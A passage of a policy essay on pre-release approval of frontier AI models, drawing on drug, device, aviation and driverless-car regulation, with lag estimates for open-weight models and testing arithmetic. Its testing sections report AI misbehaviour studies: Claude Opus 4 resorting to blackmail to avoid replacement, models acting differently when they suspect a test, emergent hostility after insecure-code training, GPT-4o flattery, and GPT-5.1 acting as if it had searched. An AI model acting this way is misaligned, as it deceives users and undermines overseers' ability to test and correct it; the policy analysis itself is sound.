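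Distillation imitates a model by training on its answers, so outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. A public hosted release lets them query it, while a preview for a few partners gives them less opportunity. The copy may also match the original better in some skills than in others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did much worse than the leading American models at offensive hacking. A regulator therefore couldn't assume that a distilled copy had all the original's dangerous skills, and certainly couldn't assume that it had the original's safeguards.

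### How far behind are open-weight models?

Rivals can also reach the same ability without stealing or imitating anything. The most recent estimate of how long this takes, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

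On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. In October, before Amazon released Ergo, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) listed four key open-weight models of the year, all of them Chinese.

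Other measurements give different lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the research group's own estimates, put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Open models seem to be further behind on hacking, which matters most for current American policy. AISI matched GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and to one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the newer GLM-5.3. The longest estimate is CAISI's for DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

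| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo (United States) | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
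| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | Five fields, including hacking | 8 months |

AISI had found that the open models of early and mid-2025 lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking ability had narrowed by the following summer. It warned that the narrowing might not continue, because two closed models had made unusually large gains in April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

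### What a 30-day or a 10-month review would buy

The lag between closed models and comparable open-weight ones limits how long a review can keep a capability from attackers. Suppose a developer submits a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws. The review takes *R* months, and a comparable open-weight model appears *N* months after submission, whatever the regulator does. If defenders have to wait for approval like everyone else, they can use the closed model for *N* − *R* months before attackers get the open one. If the review takes *N* months or more, defenders get no head start.

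The table compares a 30-day review, the longest period of government access in the June executive order, with the FDA's ten-month target for reviewing an ordinary drug.

| Open model appears after | Defenders' head start with a 30-day review | Defenders' head start with a 10-month review | Time the open model is available while the 10-month review continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | None | 7 months |
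| 4 months | 3 months | None | 6 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | None | 3 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 2 months | None |

The result changes if trusted defenders get the closed model on the first day of the review, because they then have the full *N* months however long the review lasts. A long review might still be worthwhile, because it gives testers time to find faults and keeps attackers from jailbreaking the hosted version. But with a lag of three months, attackers could use the open model for the last seven months of a ten-month review.

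The example may make long reviews look less useful than they are. Published lags are measured from the date a closed model goes on sale, but its developer may have had it for months by then, so *N* could be larger than the measurements suggest. If open-weight developers learn from a closed model's answers, a longer review would also slow them down.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a version of early access by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of the public. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 followed in August. In a comparison Blanco describes, it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, versus 56 for Mythos Preview. The defenders therefore had a head start of about four months.

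After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

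In 30 days, a software company with early access could search its most exposed products, repair the worst flaws and arrange for users to get the fixes as soon as it publishes them. Hospitals would find this much harder. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A hospital may need many months to replace old equipment, so it would gain more from an early warning than from a long review of the model.

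Open models help the many defenders who would never be on a list of trusted partners. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Z.ai defends its own release by arguing that small security teams should have tools that closed developers give only to a few chosen partners.

### How countries came to accept each other's approvals

An approval requirement in one country would have more effect if other countries accepted that country's decisions or adopted its standards. Aviation and drug regulators have achieved some of this cooperation, but it took decades.

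Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. Accepting a foreign approval of a design usually requires a separate agreement between two governments. The United States and the European Union signed one in 2008 that took effect in 2011. Each side can still examine parts of a design itself, and does so when it has doubts. After the 737 MAX crashes, Europe's regulator carried out its own review and let the aircraft return about two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines didn't fly passengers on it again until January 2023.

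China has also had to wait for foreign approval. It certified its own airliner, the C919, in 2022, but in 2025 the head of Europe's aviation safety agency expected the agency's review to take another three to six years. European airlines can't fly the plane until that review ends. By contrast, a Chinese open-weight model reaches Europe as soon as someone there downloads it.

European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American approach, though their looser standards might have pulled American ones down. Carpenter and Ezell describe how European regulators once accepted cheaper trials and summaries in place of full data, and approved drugs more easily than the FDA. Many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. Thalidomide was one reason for the change, and Europe's common market passed its first drug directive in 1965. Companies that wanted to sell in the United States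 also had to run trials that satisfied the FDA, so stricter European rules added less to their costs.

Even close allies were slow to rely on each other's regulators. The United States and the EU still approve drugs separately, and although they agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, they didn't fully do so for human medicines until 2019. Each side first had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were good enough.

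AI regulators would have to build that trust while still working out how to test models. Carpenter and Ezell think shared minimum rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because a dangerous model can do harm across borders. They also see a drawback, since countries with identical rules can't learn from each other's experiments.

### Would a national gate only hold back domestic firms?

Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that American companies would bear the costs and delays of pre-approval while anyone could still download open-weight models from abroad. Castro compares this to restricting encryption, where limits on mainstream American products would do little to stop determined criminals. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) raises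 the commercial concern that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

The White House's voluntary review may leave out the models that nobody can switch off after release. According to The Next Web, it covers certain closed models, which their developers could switch off, but reportedly no open ones so far. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that Washington also debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

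Castro's objection is much stronger against a slow review than a fast one. He cites the years the FAA takes to certify a new aircraft, and a delay anywhere near that long would ruin an AI developer. But even at the shortest lag measured above, a 30-day review would end two months before a comparable open model appeared. Until then, the most capable models in the world would be closed and mostly American, and an American review requirement would cover them.

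An approval requirement can also apply to foreign products. A foreign drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, just as an American one does, and it accepts the cost because the American market is so valuable. An AI law could similarly keep unapproved models out of app stores, cloud services and business software. Z.ai and DeepSeek sell access to their models as well as giving the weights away, so they could lose sales. The threat of exclusion would influence companies that want lawful customers, but not a criminal with a copy of the weights.

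The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. A lag of about three months suggests that the restrictions haven't kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, though the lag might be shorter without them. However, in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, says that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

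Chip controls do even less to limit the use of a model that is already public, because running a model costs far less than training it. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Most people who want to run a large model have to rent the machines, so governments could require cloud companies to refuse to offer models that had failed a review, somewhat as a pharmacist refuses to fill a prescription. This rule would not reach groups that own their hardware, or customers who rent a bare machine and load the model themselves. It would also become less effective over time as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

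Foreign developers sometimes hold back part of a release, as Z.ai did for two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote one observer who saw the delay as a sign that Chinese companies are getting better at managing the risks of open weights. The American and Chinese governments could try to extend this practice by agreeing that their developers will withhold the weights of models with strong hacking skills for a fixed period, while defenders in both countries use the models to repair software. Each government would still need a way to check that the other's developers had complied.

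## What happens to an approval when the product keeps changing?

The developer of a hosted model can change it overnight for every customer. If a regulator had approved the earlier version, someone would have to decide whether that approval still covered the new one. Drug, device and aircraft regulators make similar decisions whenever a manufacturer changes how a drug is made, a device's software or an aircraft's wing, and none of them repeats the whole review for every change.

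### How regulators sort changes by risk

An American drug company must tell the FDA about every change to the conditions in its approval, but it doesn't always have to wait for an answer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sets the wait according to how much the change might harm the drug's quality, safety or effectiveness.

| Possible harm | When the company may ship the changed drug | Examples |
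|---|---|---|
| Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | A new formula; a new method of synthesis that may alter impurities |
| Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects | Different equipment for finishing a protein drug at a larger scale |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has chosen | As soon as the FDA receives notice | An extra quality test; a stronger warning on the label |
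| Minimal | At once, with a description in the next annual report | Less colouring; a small change to the code stamped on a tablet |

The rule for stronger warnings would be useful for AI because it lets a company make a product safer without waiting for approval. A law that required approval for every change could leave customers with a weak safeguard while officials reviewed a better one, such as the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 jailbreak. The FDA keeps some control over quick changes, since it can order a company to stop shipping the drug if it later rejects the change.

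The manufacturer of a cleared medical device must generally file again if a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The manufacturer first judges whether a change meets this standard, and records its reasons if it decides not to file. A software change that only strengthens cybersecurity usually needs no new clearance.

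Aviation law separates minor design changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, from major ones. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the changed parts meet the rules. Manufacturers would often prefer to use the rules that applied when the FAA first certified the design, perhaps decades ago. The *changed-product rule*, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates*, requires a change and everything it affects to meet current rules, with some exceptions. The main one covers changes that the FAA doesn't consider significant. A change always counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

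The FAA (2000) adopted this rule because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more old designs with many changes. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explains that small approved changes had added up to large differences from the original product. The agency therefore considers each change together with the relevant earlier ones, which might have helped with surgical mesh. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. That leaves a lot of room for amendment, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a version of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

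Companies other than the original manufacturer also modify aircraft, for instance by turning old airliners into freighters. For a major change, such a company needs a *supplemental type certificate*, which covers its modification and the effect on the rest of the aircraft. An AI law could apply the same rule to a company that further trains another developer's model, making it responsible for what it changed. The rule would be much harder to enforce for open-weight models.

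### Approving changes before the manufacturer makes them

All these rules work best when changes are occasional. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. But a company that sells machine-learning software may want to retrain it whenever new data arrive. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting such a company get approval for future changes along with the product, in a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025.

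A plan works as follows, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025):

1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as reducing false alarms or supporting another scanner. They must stay within the device's intended use.
2. For each change, it sets out what data it will use, which parts of the model it may retrain, what tests the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update, monitor it and reverse it if necessary.
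3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new filing, as long as it follows the plan exactly. It records what it did and tells users what has changed.

If the new version fails a test, or the manufacturer has to use a different method, the plan no longer covers the change. Selling the changed device anyway would generally be illegal.

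The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The manufacturer could retrain it to catch more of them without a new filing, because the plan covers that change. But using the same images to teach the software to spot a collapsed lung would require a new filing, even if it did that equally well.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, a system that analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring with no known cause). The FDA authorised Fibresolve with a change plan. The first version used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the system uses version 1.

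The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Under the plan, version 2 could be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 at either finding the disease or ruling it out, after allowing for chance. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the two differences were −1.2 and −0.5 points, so version 2 was well within the limit on both.

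The improvement was small enough to be chance, and at least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. A 10-point margin could also let through a version that was slightly worse. If each later version only had to come within 10 points of the one before, the losses could add up, so it matters that version 2 had to be compared with the version the FDA had reviewed. A similar rule limits predicate creep. A competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version from before the planned changes, until the FDA clears a later one.

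Few companies use change plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Dabek and colleagues think unidentified barriers are holding companies back, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). One barrier may be that a company has to know what it will want to change before it has sold the first version.

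The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism. A provider of a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for future changes that it defined at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed those definitions must be.

A device built on another company's general-purpose model creates a further problem, because that company may change its model without asking the device manufacturer. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices with 26 questions for the public (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* reports that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

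### Approving the company instead of the product

A regulator could also avoid reviewing every version by judging whether the company is good at making safe software. The FDA tried this from 2017 with its precertification pilot. It recruited nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, and examined how they designed, tested and maintained their products. If a company did well, the FDA hoped to require less for each new product and rely more on data about how the product performed in use.

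The pilot ended in September 2022 without a working programme. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) attributes much of this to the law. The agency had limited the pilot to nine companies because federal paperwork law requires special approval before an agency asks ten or more for the same information. It could formally test the idea only through the De Novo route, for which few of the companies' products qualified. Any special controls it set for one of those products would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. It also couldn't make participants supply more information than existing law required.

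The FDA concluded that the programme wasn't practical under its current powers and would need a new law. It also concluded that appraising a company could replace some of the repeated paperwork about how it develops software, but that for moderate-risk devices as a whole it couldn't replace a review of how well each device works on patients and resists attack. The pilot covered too few products to show whether companies with good processes make safer devices.

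Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a different case for regulating companies. They want the law to cover any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year, instead of any model trained above a compute threshold. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Once a drug has left the factory, they argue, the company can do little to make it more dangerous, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank fails, which is one reason governments regulate banks as institutions. At an AI developer, a stolen secret, a saboteur on the staff or a fault in one model can endanger everything else the company runs.

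Their approach also avoids having to define a new model. A developer can train an old model further, combine several, or connect one to new software, and under a rule for products, lawyers would argue about which of these made a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the developer report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would separately report any decision likely to increase a system's abilities substantially, whatever it called the result.

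The definition of a new model would then matter less, but someone, at first the developer, would still have to judge whether an increase was substantial. OpenAI misjudged the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that the approach would miss dangerous models from smaller companies if dangerous abilities spread widely. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, and their framework could support anything from public reports to the kind of supervision a nuclear plant gets.

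The FDA's experience doesn't contradict Ball and Ramakrishnan. The pilot tested whether trust in a company could replace product reviews, while they are mainly concerned with which companies the law should cover and what regulators should examine. Their proposal also doesn't replace a release gate, because a regulator that supervised the whole company could still require approval for its riskiest releases.

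### Driverless cars: approval for particular conditions

California already requires separate permits for testing and releasing self-driving cars, whose software is constantly updated. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deploying the cars to the public. A company generally can't charge for rides during testing. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

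The deployment permit specifies where and when the car may drive itself, including the types of road, the area and the weather. The company can improve its software within those conditions, but it needs the DMV's agreement before it extends them, for example to a new city. The DMV therefore doesn't have to approve every software update, but it has to trust the company to test them properly, since a bad update could make the car more dangerous on a street where it already drives.

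The state can also withdraw permissions separately. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

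On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a freeway construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. A good average doesn't show that the cars can handle an unusual situation such as a closed freeway. By restricting only freeway driving, the state could address that weakness without ending a service that seems safer than human driving overall.

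An AI permit could similarly specify which tools a hosted model may use, whether it may act without a person's approval, and who may have access. If agents misused a payment system, the regulator could withdraw permission for payments and leave the model available for other work. A complete list of conditions would be harder to write for AI than for cars, because a model that can write and run its own programs may find another way to do something its permit forbids.

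### How a year of Claude releases would fit

Anthropic's 2026 releases illustrate how much the length of a review would matter. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Raschka's comparison of open and closed models implies a date of about 1 September for Fable 5.1. The table assumes that Anthropic submitted each model for review on its actual release date and that reviews of different models could overlap.

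| Model | Actual release | After a 30-day review | After 156 days (average for 510(k) clearance) | After 10 months (target for an ordinary drug) | After 599 days (average for premarket approval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 9 April 2027 | 29 January 2028 |
| Fable 5.1 | About 1 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 22 April 2028 |
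| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 9 December 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 9 September 2027 | 30 June 2028 |

If Fable 5 had gone through a review as long as the average 510(k) clearance, it would have reached the public three days after Anthropic actually released Fable 5.2. If the review had followed the FAA's timetable of three to five years for a changed version of an aircraft, Fable 5 would arrive between 2029 and 2031.

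A fixed review period delays every model but doesn't make releases less frequent, provided the regulator has enough staff. These releases came about 76 days apart. With a 30-day review, the regulator would be working on one of Anthropic's models about 40% of the time. With a 156-day review, it would have two in progress at once, and with a ten-month review, four. If five developers released models at the same pace, it would have about 2, 10 or 20 reviews in progress at a time, depending on the length of the review. These figures leave out the cheaper models that Anthropic sells alongside Fable and any changes it made between releases.

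A regulator could keep up more easily if it fully reviewed only Fable 5 and treated later versions as changes to it. But it couldn't rely on version numbers to decide which models need a full review, because developers choose those numbers themselves. A model called 5.2 might be slightly faster than its predecessor or much better at hacking.

### When the risk changes but the model does not

A developer can also make a system more dangerous without changing the model's weights, so a regulator that compared only the weights would find no difference. The developer can connect the model to a web browser, a bank account or a company's files, or run hundreds of copies together. It can also let the model work for longer before it answers, which Ball and Ramakrishnan note can improve its performance on many tasks.

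Developers also give a model instructions, known as a system prompt, that apply to every conversation. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed an update to the instructions and code around the model, and said the underlying model wasn't the cause. An approval requirement that applied only to new models would not have covered that update, which was active for 16 hours.

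Further training changes a model's weights, and the effects can be hard to predict. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. As expected, it then wrote insecure code. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

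A change plan would have handled this badly. Manufacturers have to say in advance what a change will do and how they will test for that effect, so a plan for further training on code would naturally have focused on code. The FDA's guidance also calls for checks that other aspects of performance haven't got worse. That works for Fibresolve because it has one job and two main measures of success, but the developer of a general-purpose model can check only the behaviour it thinks of.

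In April 2025, an ordinary update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter people excessively and encourage their doubts and anger. The new version had done well in automated tests, and users who tried it had seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that could have stopped the launch checked specifically for flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

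Device law also may not require a new filing for an unexpected ability until the manufacturer wants to advertise it. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that detects when a patient's condition is becoming unstable, and finds that it can now predict the problem beforehand. The company needs a new filing before it adds that claim to the label. But users of a general-purpose model can discover that it has become better at breaking into computers even if the developer never advertises it.

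Change plans could still work for AI updates with a narrow purpose, such as making a model cheaper to run or strengthening a filter. For further training and new tools, a regulator and developer could agree on a set of tests and limits instead of a predicted effect. The developer could release the update if every result stayed within the limits, and would otherwise need a fuller review. The tests would have to cover the whole system, including its tools and instructions.

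## How could a regulator test a product with no fixed use?

A regulator has to know what a product is for before deciding how to test it. Drug and device companies provide this information by stating an intended use. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can't state a useful one, because customers will use the same model to write software, ask about chest pain and run agents that spend money.

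### What intended use decides

A drug's intended use determines who takes part in its trials, what counts as success, what it is compared with and which side effects are worth accepting. The table contrasts a typical drug for preventing migraine with a general-purpose model.

| What the tester must decide | Migraine drug | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with frequent migraines | Anyone with internet access, including children and criminals |
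| Endpoint (the result that counts) | Fewer days with migraine each month | Different for every task |
| Comparison | A placebo or an existing drug | A search engine, an expert, an older model or nothing |
| Benefit and risk | Fewer headaches against the drug's side effects | Benefits to some people against harm to others |

The same drug can be unacceptable for one use and valuable for another. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful skin complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The drug was still as dangerous to a foetus as it had been in 1960. But these patients had much more to gain than a pregnant woman with nausea, and doctors and pharmacists had to follow strict rules to prevent pregnancies. Without a stated use, the FDA couldn't have said whether thalidomide was safe enough to sell.

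A model that explains a software flaw may help one person repair it and another exploit it, so a regulator can't weigh benefit against risk for a single typical user. The AI Now Institute adds that organisations often buy AI systems to use on other people. An employer may benefit from software that screens job applicants while the applicants are harmed by its mistakes.

### Off-label drugs and the doctor's second check

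Medicine has some experience with products that people use for purposes the regulator never reviewed. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug *off-label*, meaning for a disease or type of patient, or at a dose, that its label doesn't cover. The FDA controls what companies sell and promote, but generally not how doctors practise.

David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in the United States was off-label, and that about three-quarters of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. In a 2016 study of 46,021 patients in Quebec, Tewodros Eguale and colleagues found that off-label uses without strong evidence led to harmful side effects about 54% more often than approved uses. Off-label uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones.

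Some harms appear only when doctors combine approved products. The FDA had approved the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and phentermine separately, each for short-term use. In the 1990s doctors prescribed them together for months at a time, a combination the agency had never reviewed. In 1997 doctors reported unusual heart valve disease in 24 women who had taken both, and the manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine. AI users similarly connect models to tools and to other models in ways the developer never tested.

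With off-label drugs, though, a trained person who knows the patient decides whether to accept the risk, and can lose their licence or be held liable for a bad decision. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the equivalent professions and legal rules for AI are still at an early stage. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a contract can check the draft, but when a teenager asks the same model about a drug overdose, no trained person checks the answer before the teenager reads it.

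### What 3,000 clean tests prove

A regulator could test a model on a large number of varied tasks. The arithmetic is the same as for aircraft failures, with trials in place of flight hours. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no serious failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. So 3,000 trials without a serious failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

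For a drug, that may be good enough. If none of 3,000 trial participants suffers liver failure and 100,000 patients later take the drug, the bound allows for up to 100 cases. Doctors might accept that risk in a cancer drug, and they could watch for early signs of liver damage.

A model that handled a billion requests a day and failed on one in a thousand would fail a million times a day. To show with 95% confidence that it would fail less than once a day, a tester would need about 3 billion clean trials. AI tests are much cheaper than test flights, but even 3 million clean trials could not rule out 1,000 failures a day. The tester also has to recognise each failure, and if an automatic grader misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

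The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Attackers break both assumptions because they choose their requests deliberately and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a model's safeguards, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A model could therefore pass 3,000 tests and still fail against one attacker who automates the attempts. Once the attacker finds wording that works reliably, other people can copy it, and the average failure rate in testing becomes a poor measure of the danger.

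Test results can also be correlated. A tester might write 30 questions and produce 100 versions of each. If all the versions of a question pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 10%. The same problem appears after release because every copy of a model has the same weights. A fault in a widely used model can affect millions of conversations on the same day, whereas one patient's bad reaction to a drug doesn't cause the next patient's.

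### Harms that nobody has listed

The rule of three works only if the tester knows what a failure looks like. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that testers of advanced AI would know this. They start with the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Drug regulators have largely avoided this problem for well-studied harms. For example, cancer researchers have a field that studies how treatments damage the heart.

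Carpenter and Ezell see a deeper problem with AI, because some of the harms may never have happened before or even occurred to anyone. They cite Nassim Taleb's warning against treating the worst event on record as the worst that could happen. Red teaming helps only partly, because testers tend to look for harms they can already imagine. Financial regulators made this mistake before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

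Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining several kinds of evidence, including tests in realistic settings and studies of a model's internal workings. These could reveal problems no one had thought to ask about, though researchers can't yet read a large model's internals well enough to certify that it is safe. A regulator can't refuse every model for which someone can describe a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell reject that rule too, and say that a worst-case analysis should also consider how people would respond to the disaster.

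### When the model knows it is a test

Pre-release tests have another weakness that drug trials don't share, which is that a model may recognise a test and act differently. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

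Models can behave very differently when they conclude that they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email, from which the models learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. When asked to consider whether the scenario was real, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real and 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. These figures don't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. Later that year, Anthropic tested the cause more directly by suppressing the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspecting a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

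By February 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had begun to limit what outside testers could conclude. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, saw no severe misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without many more experiments. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, which led Claude Mythos 5 to break into some.

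Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using material from real use. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that it had replayed past ChatGPT conversations with new models in place of the old ones. The replays showed that GPT-5.1 would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method is promising for finding ordinary faults but weaker for testing new abilities, because people may not yet have asked any model to do what the new one can do.

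### Approving each application

A regulator could focus on the products companies build with a model, which have a fixed use, rather than on the model itself. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style rules fit best here, because a regulator can check whether a particular product is safe and does what its seller claims. Listing every possible harm of the underlying model may be infeasible. For underlying models, the institute proposes mandatory documentation, including of their training data, and suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks that spread through a whole system.

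Reviewing each application separately would work well for software that reads X-rays or decides who gets a loan. It wouldn't cover medical advice from a general chatbot unless the law treated the chatbot as a medical product. It also wouldn't stop criminals from building hacking tools, because they don't apply for permission. And if 500 applications used the same model, separate reviewers might each overlook the same fault.

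### Testing for a few catastrophes

Anthropic's proposal would instead judge the model, but only for four listed dangers, such as biological weapons. With a specific danger to test for, the tester can again define a population, an endpoint and a comparison. In a 2025 trial, for example, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

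Even when a regulator tests for a specific danger, the result can depend on the choice of endpoint. A written plan is a surrogate measure, as tumour shrinkage is for survival in a cancer trial, and someone with a good plan may still fail in a laboratory. In a trial that the research group Active Site published in 2026, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it didn't measure what the much stronger models of late 2026 would add. The result still suggests that a regulator should be wary of relying on written tests alone.

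A model could also pass all four reviews and still give dangerous medical advice or encourage a user's delusions, because the short list doesn't cover those harms. Lawmakers could extend the list after each new kind of accident, but that wouldn't protect the people hurt in the first one.

### Asking the developer for an argument

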